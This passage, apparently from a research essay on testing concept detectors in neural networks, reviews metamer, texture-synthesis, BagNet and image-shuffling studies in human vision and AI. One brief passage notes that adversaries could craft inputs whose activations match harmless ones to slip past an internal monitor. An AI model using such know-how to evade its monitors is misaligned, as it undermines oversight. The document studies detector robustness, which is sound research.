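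Tests of concept detectors involve the same choices. A detector may give similar scores to several images synthesized to match a dog photograph's statistics but a much higher score to the photograph itself, so the comparison has to include the photograph. If every synthesis starts from noise, the test may also miss other images with the same statistics that the detector would score differently.

### Crowding

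If you look straight ahead, you can often read a single letter off to one side. It becomes unreadable when other letters are close to it, although it doesn't look blurred. This effect is called *crowding*. According to a rule of thumb called Bouma's law, crowding happens when the neighbours are closer to the letter than about half its distance from the point of gaze.

Ruth Rosenholtz and colleagues explain crowding as a consequence of summary statistics. If the visual system keeps only the statistics of a region that contains both a letter and its neighbours, it retains many of the strokes and corners but loses the information about which letter each belongs to. To test this, they asked people to look directly at statistic-matched copies of crowded displays. If the explanation is right, a display that is hard to read in peripheral vision should have copies that are hard to read when viewed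 directly.

Freeman and Simoncelli ran a similar test in which five observers identified the middle one of three letters, centred 6 degrees from the point of gaze. At spacings of 1.1, 1.5 and 2 degrees, the observers were right about 50%, 65% and 80% of the time. They then looked directly at copies of these displays. With a scaling of 0.5, accuracy on the copies was, on average, within about 2 percentage points of accuracy on the real letters. It was about 15 points higher than on the real letters with a scaling of 0.4, and about 27 points lower with 0.6.

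Wallis and colleagues accept that summary statistics can explain how well people do on tasks like this, but they object to the claim that the statistics also explain what a scene looks like. The middle letter may be just as hard to identify in a copy as in the original, even if the copy looks different in other ways. So matching performance on one task is weaker evidence that the statistics explain appearance than finding that people can't tell the images apart.

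### Metamers of whole scenes

All these copies look strange when viewed directly, but newer methods can produce images that look like ordinary photographs. *Generating Metamers of Human Scene Understanding* (Raina, Leite and colleagues, 2026) presents MetamerGen, which uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. MetamerGen takes a blurred version of a scene and detailed features from the places where a viewer looked, then fills in the rest.

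Forty-five people viewed photographs of scenes while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each photograph disappeared after one to ten *fixations*, the brief pauses between eye movements. Five seconds later, a second image appeared for a fifth of a second, and the viewer said whether it was the same as the first. Viewers answered "same" for 29.4% of the images that MetamerGen had generated from their own fixations. Another 12 people saw images generated from randomly chosen locations and answered "same" for 27.7% of them, a difference that is not statistically significant. So there is little evidence that using the viewer's own fixations made the images more convincing overall.

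In a separate experiment with ten viewers, the full system's images passed as the original 54.5% of the time. Images based only on the blurred scene passed 45.8% of the time, and those based only on the detailed features passed 8.4% of the time. A convincing layout evidently matters more than accurate detail in a few places.

These are metamers in a looser sense than Freeman and Simoncelli's. After five seconds, a viewer may answer "same" because they have forgotten a detail they saw clearly. Raina and colleagues found that similarity in meaning was the best predictor of "same" answers, but the image features they selected explained only about 4% of the variation in those answers. Generated scenes are also difficult to use as statistic-matched inputs, because an image generated from a blurred kitchen will probably still show a kitchen, and a kitchen detector should fire on it.

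Kamao and colleagues look for metamers more directly. They start with a photograph and change its Gram statistics in a chosen direction, using the viewer's answers to decide how large to make the change on later trials. People were less sensitive to changes in statistics from an early layer of an image network than from a late layer, so we can't judge how visible a change is from its size in the network's statistics alone.

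### Brain areas named after categories

Neuroscientists name some brain areas much as AI researchers name concept detectors. The *fusiform face area* responds more to faces than to other things, and the *parahippocampal place area* responds more to places. More broadly, parts of the object-responsive cortex respond more to animals than to inanimate objects, or more to large objects than to small ones. Any of these differences could come from visual features that usually go with the category.

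Long, Yu and Konkle (2018), in *Mid-level visual features underlie the high-level categorical organization of the ventral stream*, tested this with *texforms*, pictures of animals and objects distorted by a texture synthesis algorithm. The distortion removed clear contours but kept local texture and a coarse impression of form. People could no longer tell what the pictures showed. According to *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, the texforms still produced the same large-scale pattern of animal and object preferences across the cortex as the recognisable pictures. Long and colleagues conclude that coarse texture and form account for a substantial part of this organisation, without requiring recognition of an intact object.

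As Kramer, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization*, people can't identify texforms but can still sort them into animals and objects, or into big and small things. Texforms of animals therefore remove the concept "dog" more thoroughly than the concept "animal", so it would be too strong to say that the cortex is mistaking texture for animals. Whether a response is a false alarm depends on which of these concepts we are testing.

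Other researchers took the opposite approach and matched the shapes of animals and objects, pairing a snake with a rope, for example. They still found some brain regions that responded more strongly to the animals and others that responded more strongly to the objects. Differences in shape therefore don't fully explain these responses, although no set of matched pairs can remove every visual difference between animals and objects.

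Coggan and colleagues (2019) scrambled images of faces and places in two ways, either locally or across the whole picture. The face and place areas were more selective for their preferred category when the scrambling was local. They also responded less when locally scrambled images from that category were repeated, a sign that the images were engaging the area's usual mechanisms. Repeating globally scrambled images did not reduce the response. The preference for faces therefore depends partly on features that survive local scrambling, and the result of a scrambling test can depend on how much the scrambling destroys.

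Brain imaging averages over many neurons, but the same question arises for single *face cells*. In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, Bardon and colleagues (2022) used a generative network to evolve images that made individual face cells in monkeys respond strongly. People judged these images clearly different from real faces and only slightly more face-like than images evolved for other cells. Face cells responded more strongly to natural images that people found more face-like, but this relationship disappeared for the evolved images. Bardon and colleagues argue that face cells respond to visual features rather than to faces as a category.

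The evolved images are good evidence that a strong response from a cell doesn't guarantee that a face is present. They leave open the cell's role in the monkey's life, because an image can be an effective stimulus without being what the cell normally signals. A cell that helps a monkey recognise faces might respond even more strongly to an exaggerated combination of face features. We also can't tell from human ratings whether a monkey would see a face in the images.

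In *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, Vinken and colleagues (2023) measured face cells' responses to hundreds of objects that weren't faces, rather than only to the images that excite the cells most. A cell's responses to these objects predicted how strongly it preferred faces. Features from networks trained to recognise objects in general accounted for this relationship, but colour and simple shape did not. This counts against the idea that face cells use features found only in faces. The cells may still distinguish faces very well, because a combination of general features could be enough to do so.

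### What later stages can extract

Information about an object's arrangement may not be lost even if an area's responses barely change when we scramble the object. In *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022) showed people one natural image of an object with two synthetic images that contained similar complex features in a different arrangement. People could easily pick out the natural image, but the researchers could not do so from brain-imaging responses in category-selective areas. Poor measurements don't seem to explain this, because the same responses predicted how people sorted images into categories.

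However, Jagadeesh and Gardner could recover more information about the natural arrangement when they weighted the responses differently for each image. The failure was in comparing the responses as a whole, not in the responses alone. An invented example with two cells shows how this can happen:

| Image | Cell A | Cell B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact object | 10 | 1 |
| First scrambled copy | 0 | 0 |
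| Second scrambled copy | 20 | 0 |

If we treat the two responses as coordinates, the intact object is about 10.05 units from each copy, while the copies are 20 units apart. The intact object is therefore the least unusual of the three by overall distance. But a later stage that uses only cell B can identify it every time if cell B is reliable enough.

Jagadeesh's dissertation, *Texture and object representation for human visual perception* (2022), suggests that the visual cortex provides a large set of features, and that attention and the current task determine which ones we use and how we combine them. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* reports consistent evidence from monkeys. Responses in inferotemporal cortex, a late area for object vision, grouped new objects by texture more than by shape, but contained reliable information about both. Later processing could therefore make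 more use of shape.

In *The Role of Visual and Semantic Properties*, scrambled objects from different categories produced distinct patterns of brain response. These patterns emerged much as they did for intact objects but faded sooner, so someone who looked only at the early responses could miss the difference.

If two images produce exactly the same responses at one stage, and nothing reaches later stages by another route, then no later stage can distinguish them. But if the responses differ even slightly, a later stage may use that difference, and a measure of overall similarity doesn't show whether it does.

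Similarly, even if one unit in a neural network responds equally to a dog and to a texture copy of the dog, the network may still distinguish them by combining that unit with others. To find out, we have to test the network's later layers and final answer on the same pair of images.

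## Generating metamers from a network's own activations

We can read every activation in a neural network, which we can't do for a person's visual system. This lets us build a model metamer, an image whose activations match a photograph's at a chosen stage of the network, and ask people what they see in it. If people see a dog in the photograph but not in the metamer, the network has lost the difference between the two images by that stage.

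Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019), in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, made model metamers for image and speech networks. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the test to many more networks and tried several ways to improve the results.

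### Building a model metamer

The procedure begins with a natural image. A computer runs it through the network and records the activations *A* at one stage, for example every number in the output of one layer. It then does the same with an image of random noise, which gives activations *A′*, and calculates the loss

loss = ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared activations. Next it works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss, adjusts all the pixels to reduce it, and repeats. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. Feather and colleagues took 24,000 of these steps per metamer, and started from noise so as not to favour any kind of object.

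Suppose a stage has only two activations, which are 3 and 4 for the photograph and 3 and 3.5 for the current image. The difference between the two lists has length 0.5 and *A* has length 5, so the loss is 0.5/5 = 0.1.

The loss never quite reaches zero, so there has to be a rule for when a match is good enough. Feather and colleagues measured each match with two kinds of correlation and with the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels,

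SNR = 10 log₁₀( Σx² / Σ(x − y)² )

where *x* and *y* are corresponding activations for the photograph and the metamer. In the example this is 10 log₁₀(25/0.25), or 20 decibels. They also calculated all three measures for a million random pairs of training images, and rejected a metamer if any of its values fell within the distribution for those pairs. The network also had to give the metamer the same label as the photograph. Very few images passed the first check and failed the second.

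The matches that passed generally had correlations close to 1, though they were not exact. The small variations in match quality didn't predict which metamers people could recognise.

Some networks contain shortcuts that carry information around a stage, so Feather and colleagues used only stages where all the branches had rejoined. A close match there would carry through to the network's answer, though earlier stages can respond quite differently to the two images. The method works on any network whose operations let the computer calculate these small adjustments, and *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies it to networks that take graphs as input.

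### What people recognised

Feather and colleagues asked people to name what they saw, rather than to judge whether two images looked the same, as in the studies of peripheral vision. Asking whether the images looked the same would be too strict a test here, because a network trained only to name objects doesn't have to preserve the differences that let people easily tell two dogs apart.

The image experiment started with 400 photographs from 16 categories, such as bears, clocks and trucks. Each image appeared for 0.3 seconds, followed by a noise pattern, and the participant then clicked on one of 16 icons, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. In the speech version, participants heard a two-second clip and identified the word in the middle of it from a list of 793. In the laboratory, participants were right 89% of the time with natural images and 86% of the time with natural speech.

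The team tested ten standard image networks, five of them trained on especially large datasets. Metamers from early stages mostly looked like the original photographs, and people could name them. Recognition declined from stage to stage, to near chance at the last ones, although the networks classified the metamers as reliably as the photographs. Many of the late metamers looked like noise. People's wrong answers followed no reliable pattern, so these metamers don't seem to have resembled another category either. Two speech networks gave the same result, and their late metamers sounded like noise.

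Other networks often couldn't recognise the metamers either. When shown late-stage metamers from ResNet50, a standard network, the other image networks generally gave the wrong label. Across 219 stages of the image networks, the metamers that other networks recognised well were largely the ones that people recognised well. Feather and colleagues concluded that each network has *idiosyncratic invariances*, meaning that it ignores differences that people and other networks do not. Networks trained on the same photographs can therefore agree on which photographs show dogs but give different labels to a noise-like image that one of them classifies as a dog.

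Human labels in the training data don't explain why metamers from late layers are unrecognisable, because four networks trained without labels produced unrecognisable ones too. This happened even though their training had explicitly encouraged them to respond similarly to different versions of one image.

*Adversarial training* helped more. It teaches a network to correctly label images with adversarial perturbations, which are changes calculated to make a network give a different answer and are usually too small for people to notice. All five adversarially trained image networks in the main comparison had more recognisable metamers than their standard counterparts. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this benefit.

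There is only weak evidence that the metamers became more recognisable because the networks had become harder to fool. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that resisted perturbations better did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (correlation 0.31). In the McGovern Institute's article about the study (2023), Feather said that the researchers don't really know why this kind of training has such a large effect.

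Logically, the two properties also need not go together. An adversarial perturbation changes the network's answer while people still see the same object, whereas a model metamer leaves the network's answer unchanged but people no longer see the object.

Reducing *aliasing* also helped. Networks usually shrink their feature maps from stage to stage, and if they don't smooth them first, fine patterns can turn into coarse ones that weren't in the image. Feather and colleagues compared two versions of AlexNet, an older image network. One smooths its maps, and the other has a first stage that imitates the primate visual cortex. The two were about equally resistant to adversarial perturbations, but the version with smoothing had much more recognisable metamers. Most of the gain was at intermediate stages, with little improvement at the end.

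No network's late metamers were as recognisable as natural images. The scores may also overstate how recognisable the better networks' metamers were, because a participant with 16 options can often do better than chance on a badly distorted image, for example by guessing that a pale blob on a blue background is more likely to be an aeroplane than an oven.

### Interpreting a metamer that looks like noise

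If a network responds to a noisy image just as it did to a photograph of a dog, its response doesn't require a visible dog. But the metamer is poor evidence that the network was relying on texture.

People saw only noise in the metamer, so the late activations evidently don't determine the visible texture of the dog's fur any more than they determine the dog's shape. If they did determine the texture, the metamer would contain patches of fur, like the texture copies that Gatys and colleagues made. The metamer still has the same Gram matrix as the photograph at the matched stage, because that matrix is calculated from the activations. Texture copies look like textures because they also match the original's Gram matrices at earlier layers.

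Feather and colleagues also tested two networks trained on photographs repainted in the style of various paintings, the method Geirhos and colleagues had used to make networks rely less on texture. These networks' metamers were just as hard to recognise as those of the standard networks. Reliance on texture is therefore not enough to explain the noise.

To find out whether texture statistics are enough to trigger a detector, we have to show it an input that has the concept's texture statistics but not the concept itself.

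| | Model metamer | Statistic-matched input |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | Activations at one stage | Chosen summary statistics |
| What we measure | Whether people see the concept | Whether the detector fires |
| Result that counts against the detector | People see no dog | The detector fires at a texture copy with no dog |
| What follows | The response doesn't require a visible dog | These statistics are enough for the response |

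A detector can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, it might not respond to any texture copy of a dog but still respond to certain patterns of noise. If it gives a texture copy exactly the same score as the photograph, the copy is a metamer for that detector, but a search that starts from noise might never find it. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't necessarily sample all of a network's metamers evenly.

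Recognisable metamers are weak evidence that a detector tracks the concept. A network that copied its input would pass the test without detecting anything, because the only image with the same activations would be the original photograph. Similarly, metamers from early stages are recognisable partly because those stages have discarded little of the image.

A failure also supports only a limited conclusion. Some models of hearing compute sound statistics averaged over time, and their metamers of speech are unintelligible, yet there is good evidence that people use such statistics in hearing. The failure shows only that these statistics aren't enough to recognise words. Similarly, a late stage that can't distinguish a dog from a particular patch of noise may still distinguish dogs from cats in almost every photograph.

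### Inputs that never occur in use

One could object that this doesn't matter in practice, because nobody will show a dog detector an optimised patch of noise. Feather and colleagues accept part of this objection. Networks often agree closely with people about natural images and sounds, and many different functions fit the same training data, so it isn't surprising that networks disagree about inputs far from that data.

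For a program that sorts holiday photographs, I think the objection mostly succeeds.

It is much weaker for an internal monitor, because some people will try to evade the monitor, and anyone who can read the activations can run the same kind of search. Noise that sets off the monitor is only a nuisance, but a harmful input whose activations match those of a harmless one is worse. Researchers have already built the equivalent for images by making small changes to a picture of one object until its activations match those of a picture of another, while people still see the first object.

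A possible compromise is to look for metamers that resemble natural images. Feather and colleagues added a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. This made AlexNet's metamers more recognisable, though less so than adversarial training did, and tended to worsen the activation match. At one early stage of the network, only 2 of 400 metamers passed the acceptance test under the strongest penalty. Feather and colleagues also object in principle, because the penalty supplies some of the realism that the metamer test is supposed to find in the network. This objection is right if the aim is to compare a network with human vision. More realistic images are more relevant for predicting failures in use, but a good result would then be partly due to the penalty.

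*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) matched one image to several networks. The method adjusts the image for ten steps to match the first network, ten to match the second, and so on, and repeats this cycle 4,000 times. Since each network is insensitive to different things, an image that matches all of them should contain more of what the networks have in common.

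This worked for groups of convolutional networks, whose late-stage metamers stayed recognisable to networks outside the group, unlike those from a single network. Recognition of these late-stage metamers averaged 42%, compared with less than 20% in most of the team's earlier experiments, but it varied a lot. It didn't work for groups of *transformers*, which divide an image into patches and let information pass between any of them. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking metamers that other networks still often misclassified. All these scores come from networks, so we don't know how well people would recognise the metamers.

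The ensemble results support the view that much of the noise in ordinary metamers comes from the quirks of one network. These quirks still matter because a monitor usually reads only one network. The results also suggest that requiring several different networks to agree would exclude some of the strange inputs, at least for convolutional networks.

Human feedback can also keep the images realistic. Kamao and colleagues changed a photograph's Gram statistics along directions that accounted for much of the variation among 1,000 natural images, and used viewers' answers to adjust the size of the changes. Eight people saw the original and the altered version one after the other, then one of the two again, and said which it was. Two correct answers in a row made the next alteration smaller, and a mistake made it larger, so the procedure settled near the point where people were right 71% of the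 time.

The resulting images stay close to ordinary photographs, which avoids the objection about noise. But any step along one of these directions changes the network's activations, so the altered image is no longer a metamer for the network. The experiment finds changes in activations that people miss, while the false alarms we are looking for require a visible change to the image that leaves the detector's output the same.

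### Adapting the test to one unit or probe

So far the metamers have matched a whole stage's activations, but a concept detector is often a single unit or probe. Starting from noise and matching only the detector's score constrains the image far too little.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and fixing one score typically removes only one degree of freedom. For a probe with weights (1, 2), the activations (3, 1), (1, 2) and (−95, 50) all give a score of 5, though the last pair may be unlike anything the network normally produces. A search that starts from noise will probably find some meaningless image with the right score, even for a detector that works well on every photograph we have. If nearly every detector fails the test, we can't use it to choose between them.

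Matching a whole stage of ResNet50, the 2,048 activations just before its final classification, still leaves about 148,000 degrees of freedom in the image. The adversarially trained version has the same number of activations but more recognisable metamers, so the metamers' appearance also depends on which changes to the image leave the activations the same.

The acceptance test also fails with only one number per image, because there are no activations to correlate and many random pairs of photographs will have nearly equal scores by chance. For example, two photographs of cats may both score close to zero on a dog probe. A better rule is to accept an image only if its score is above the detection threshold and within the range that the detector gives to ordinary photographs of dogs.

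One solution is to match every activation that the probe reads. If the match is exact, every probe at that stage gives the photograph and the metamer the same score, so training a better probe there can't separate them. If the match is approximate, we still need to check the scores. In the earlier example, where the activations were (3, 4) and (3, 3.5), a probe with weights (0, 10) would give scores of 40 and 35, and a threshold of 38 would separate them. The scores can differ by as much as ‖w‖ × ‖A − A′‖, so large weights can magnify a small mismatch. This version of the test also mainly evaluates the stage, and we learn little from it about why one probe is better than another.

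Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, developed a method for single units called Stretch-and-Squeeze. It searches for images that keep the unit's activation close to its value for a reference image but differ as much as possible from the reference at some earlier stage of processing. The search adjusts 4,096 numbers that feed into an image generator trained on natural images, rather than the pixels themselves. It keeps the candidates with the best trade-offs between the two goals and uses them to produce the next batch.

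They applied this to 77 output units of an adversarially trained ResNet50, each named after an object category such as "cup". The reference for each unit was an image they had optimised to excite it strongly. When the search maximised the difference in pixels, the new images were further from the reference than typical ImageNet photographs are from one another, but the unit's activation fell by 34% on average. Because the activations match only loosely, anyone using the method to test a detector should check that the new score is still in the range for real examples.

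When the images had to differ in their pixels, they differed mainly in brightness and contrast. When they had to differ at a middle stage of the network, they differed mainly in texture and colour, and at a late stage the differences included changes of viewpoint and extra copies of the object. These descriptions come from looking at the images. The middle-stage images are some evidence that these units don't depend on one particular texture, but the units could still respond to any of several textures that go with the object.

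Tausani and colleagues then generated images from photographs in 12 categories and asked 25 people to classify them. Images from the adversarially trained network were easier to recognise than those from the standard one, but the advantage shrank when the images had to differ at deeper stages. People classified the adversarially trained network's most exciting images about as well as natural photographs, so judging by those images alone would overestimate how closely the units agree with people.

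The same approach would work for an image probe, with the probe's score replacing the unit's activation. Raters should see the generated images mixed with real photographs, some with the concept and some without, and say whether the concept is present. Asking them to choose among 12 or 16 categories instead would make the detector look better than it is. Because the generator favours natural-looking images, the most useful result is a comparison of several candidate probes under the same search. Text needs a different kind of search because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts.

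## Scrambling an image and comparing with a bag-of-features network

We can test more directly than with model metamers whether summary statistics are enough to trigger a detector. One way is to scramble a photograph, keeping its local content but destroying its spatial arrangement, and see whether the detector's output changes. Another is to train a network that can't use spatial arrangement and see how well it does the same task. Brendel and Bethge (2019) did both with the image networks of the time in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*.

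### Texture copies of whole photographs

Brendel and Bethge scrambled ImageNet photographs by making texture copies of them with the Gram-matrix method of Gatys and colleagues. VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014, had an accuracy of 90.1% on the original photographs and 79.4% on the copies, many of which people find very hard to recognise. If the copies no longer show the objects, VGG-16 raised many false alarms by giving them the originals' labels.

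It's harder to draw conclusions about other networks. Gatys and colleagues took their Gram matrices from VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16, so their method preserves statistics of features similar to VGG-16's. A network with different features might depend on something that the copies have lost. Texture synthesis also failed with the features of ResNet and DenseNet, two newer families of networks, and researchers did not fully understand why.

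Some of the layout may also survive in the copies. When it includes every layer up to the fourth pooling layer, the method matches about 852,000 numbers, more than five times as many as a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains. Gatys and colleagues cut this to about 10,000 with little effect on how the textures looked. The smaller set is probably better for testing a detector, because each extra statistic could preserve a bit more of the layout.

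Gram matrices also don't capture everything that people mean by texture. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* used 5,640 pictures that people had sorted into 47 classes, such as "striped" and "woven". When a computer grouped the pictures by their Gram matrices, the groups carried at most about 2.7 bits of information about the human classes, out of a possible 5.5. Automatic grouping is a crude way to read the matrices, so they may contain more information about the classes than this.

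### BagNet

A *bag-of-features model* adds up evidence from local pieces of an image and ignores their arrangement. Older models of this type counted how often certain local patterns occurred, as one might count the words in a document. Their top five predictions included the correct ImageNet label up to 75% of the time. Brendel and Bethge built a modern version called BagNet, which learns its own features.

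BagNet computes 2,048 features from each small square patch of the image. A linear classifier then turns the features of each patch into a score for every class, and BagNet averages these scores over all the patches. The averages are the *logits*, the class scores that a network converts into probabilities at the end. Here is an invented example with three patches and two classes, a fish called the tench and a stork:

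| Patch | Evidence for "tench" | Evidence for "stork" |
|---|---|---|
| Fingers | 7 | 0 |
| Greenish background | 2 | 1 |
| Beak-like edge | 0 | 5 |
| Average | 3 | 2 |

BagNet would classify the image as "tench" wherever in the image these patches were. Brendel and Bethge limited how much of the image each feature depends on by replacing many of ResNet-50's three-by-three filters with one-by-one filters, which combine features at only a single position.

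With patches 17 pixels wide, BagNet's top five guesses included the correct label 80.5% of the time, about as often as AlexNet's. With 33-pixel patches the figure was 87.6%, although each patch covers only about 2% of the image. The strength of each patch's evidence mattered little, since at some thresholds reducing it to a yes or no lowered accuracy by only 3 or 4 percentage points.

Because each patch contributes separately, we can look up which ones produced an answer. The fingers in the table come from a real case. Photographs of tench typically show someone holding up the fish, and BagNet often recognised the class by fingers in front of a greenish background. Training on the labels didn't penalise BagNet for using fingers as a proxy for tench. It also identified book jackets mainly by their lettering, so it confused them with T-shirts and websites with text on them.

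BagNet's accuracy mainly shows that a network can label most ImageNet photographs without using any spatial arrangement that extends beyond 33 pixels. Another network's similar accuracy is therefore no evidence that it uses arrangement at a larger scale. But we can't infer that BagNet relies only on texture, because a 33-pixel patch can contain an eye or a beak, and the arrangement inside a patch can affect its score. Much of BagNet's evidence came from around the outlines of objects and from the eyes and legs of animals.

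### Comparing BagNet's answers with those of other networks

Brendel and Bethge also looked for signs that standard networks work similarly. The correlation between BagNet's logits and VGG-16's was 0.70 with 9-pixel patches, 0.79 with 17-pixel patches and 0.88 with 33-pixel patches. They rightly regard this as only a first hint, because any two accurate classifiers will have correlated outputs. Suppose two dog detectors each give the right yes-or-no answer on 90% of a set of images, half of which show dogs. Even if their mistakes are independent, their answers have a correlation of 0.64.

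A better test is whether the networks depend on the same parts of the image. Brendel and Bethge used BagNet to find the 100 most important eight-pixel-wide squares in each image, about 13% of its area, and masked them. When the squares came from the 17-pixel BagNet, ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class fell to 0.26. The best of four standard methods for finding important regions, which had full access to ResNet-50, only reduced it to 0.38. So the two networks rely on many of the same places, though not necessarily for the same reason. Masking a dog's head, for example, would impair both a network that recognises its fur and one that recognises how its eyes and nose are arranged.

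### Masking regions separately and together

A more specific test uses the fact that BagNet adds up its evidence. Suppose that masking a wheel in a photograph of a bicycle reduces the evidence for "bicycle" by 2 points, and masking the saddle reduces it by 3. Masking both must then cost a BagNet exactly 5 points, as long as the two regions are too far apart for any patch to overlap both. If *ℓ(x)* is the evidence for a class in image *x*, and each δᵢ is the change made by masking one region, then

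ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + Σδᵢ) = Σ[ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δᵢ)]

A network that uses the relation between the parts may break this rule. If one point of its evidence comes from the wheel and saddle being the right distance apart, masking either part removes that point. Masking both removes it only once, so the total loss is 4.

Brendel and Bethge divided images into squares and masked every second square in every second row, first one at a time and then all together. They then correlated the loss from masking the squares together with the sum of the losses from masking each one alone. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than about 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks showed more. So even in 2019, the best networks they tested resembled a bag-of-features model less than VGG-16 did.

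A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the losses add up. If the combined loss were always exactly half the sum, the correlation would still be 1. Additivity and indifference to arrangement are also separate properties, as four imaginary bicycle detectors show:

| | Shuffling the parts has no effect | Shuffling the parts changes the score |
|---|---|---|
| Losses add up | Adds points for a wheel and for a saddle, wherever they are | Adds points for a wheel near the bottom and for a saddle near the top |
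| Losses don't add up | Fires only if there is a wheel and a saddle somewhere | Fires only if the saddle is above the wheels |

Interactions between distant parts are therefore evidence that a network doesn't simply add up the contributions of each part, but they don't show that it uses the parts' arrangement. To test that, we also have to move the parts.

### Shuffling square pieces

The simplest way to rearrange the parts of an image is to cut it into a grid of squares and shuffle them. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) found that transformers kept more of their accuracy on shuffled images than convolutional networks did. A transformer normally receives a code for the position of each patch, but one trained without these codes still performed reasonably well and was less sensitive to shuffling than one trained with them.

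In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) gave shuffled images to networks and people. Twenty participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. The table shows how much people and some of the networks kept of their original accuracy.

| | 3 × 3 grid (75-pixel pieces) | 6 × 6 grid (37-pixel pieces) |
|---|---|---|
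| People | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% |
| DeiT, a transformer | 94% | 73% |
| CLIP, a transformer trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% |

The coarser shuffle hardly affects how well people recognise images, but this doesn't show that they ignore arrangement in intact ones. They can presumably use the arrangement when it is preserved and rely on a recognisable part, such as an ear or wheel, when it isn't. A network may do the same. A dog detector may also be right to fire on a shuffled photograph that still contains a dog's whole face.

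A large drop is ambiguous too, because shuffling can also disrupt local features. With 37-pixel pieces, only about 2% of all possible 33-pixel patches lie entirely within one piece. The shuffle would disrupt nearly everything that the 33-pixel BagNet uses, even though BagNet doesn't use long-range arrangement. ResNet-50's fall to 28% is consistent with heavy reliance on local shape, which is how Burgert and colleagues interpret it.

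Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the pieces meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied the edges from a shuffled image onto the intact original. With an eight-by-eight grid, the ResNet-50 with basic training scored 54% on images with only the edges added and 7% on shuffled images. ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, scored 91% and 35%. The edges explain much, but not all, of the older network's failure. Naseer and colleagues found a related problem with transformers, whose accuracy peaked when the shuffled pieces coincided with the patches the transformer uses, because every patch then stayed intact. Comparisons of detectors should therefore use several piece sizes and include images with only the edges added.

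Training a network on shuffled images removes the problem of unfamiliar edges, but it doesn't show what a network trained on intact images relies on. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) trained classifiers to tell which image generator had made a picture. When the pictures were shuffled in both training and testing, accuracy was 99.43% with 32-pixel pieces and 92.49% with 8-pixel pieces. Local content is evidently enough for this task, as it is for much of ImageNet, but a classifier trained on intact pictures could still work differently. *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021) tested transformers on images whose shape and texture suggest different objects. Those trained only on shuffled images classified by texture more often than one trained on ordinary images.

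### Equal accuracy with different strategies

Images whose pieces alone can't give the answer help test whether a network can use arrangement. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, used an image generator to make pairs of such images. Both images in a pair contain the same 16 square pieces, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A network gets credit only if it names both objects correctly, which guessing among the nine categories would achieve about 1% of the time.

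The 33-pixel BagNet's first guess was right for 61.28% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but it solved only 5.5% of the anagrams. BagNet's patches can span the joins between pieces, so its low anagram score also makes it unlikely that the joins reveal the answer.

Networks with similar accuracy on photographs can differ greatly on the anagrams, as two transformers of the same size show most clearly. One, trained on labelled images, classified 76.35% of ImageNet photographs correctly and solved 23.61% of the anagrams. The other, SigLIP, trained on images paired with text, classified 74.96% of the photographs correctly and solved 77.78% of the anagrams. The best of the 86 networks approached human performance, so the 2019 findings about VGG-16 and its contemporaries don't describe every current image network.

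Doshi and colleagues also examined how DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, solves the anagrams. When they let each patch in a middle layer receive information only from patches within one or two steps, the score dropped sharply. Blocking the nearby patches and leaving the distant ones made little difference. This is stronger evidence than a shuffling result because it shows that the network needs long-range connections for the task.

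However, the anagrams only test what a network can do. A network that solves them may still identify a tench in an ordinary photograph by the fingers holding it, because the photograph contains both kinds of evidence.

### Shuffling in models that combine images and text

Xia, Wang and Li (2026), in *SDCD*, asked a language model that accepts images whether a named object was present in each of 1,000 images. When the object was there, shuffling the image sharply reduced the model's evidence for "yes". When it wasn't, shuffling increased the evidence for "yes", which on average overtook the evidence for "no". Xia and colleagues conclude that the model relies on local texture once the structure is gone, and that this texture contributes to its reports of objects that aren't in the image. Uncertainty could explain part of the pattern, because a model that becomes less certain about a strange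 image will also move towards the middle in both cases. But uncertainty alone wouldn't put "yes" ahead for absent objects.

Other studies shuffle the image later, after an encoder has turned it into a sequence of vectors, called visual tokens, that are passed to the language model. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, shuffled the tokens in one model, LLaVA 1.5, and accuracy on four benchmarks fell by between 0.2 and 2.74 percentage points. Wang, Wang and Ding (2026), in *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, did the same with 13 models of up to 72 billion parameters and found a median drop of 0.8 points. Replacing the tokens with noise lowered accuracy by 38 to 50 points, so the models were using the images.

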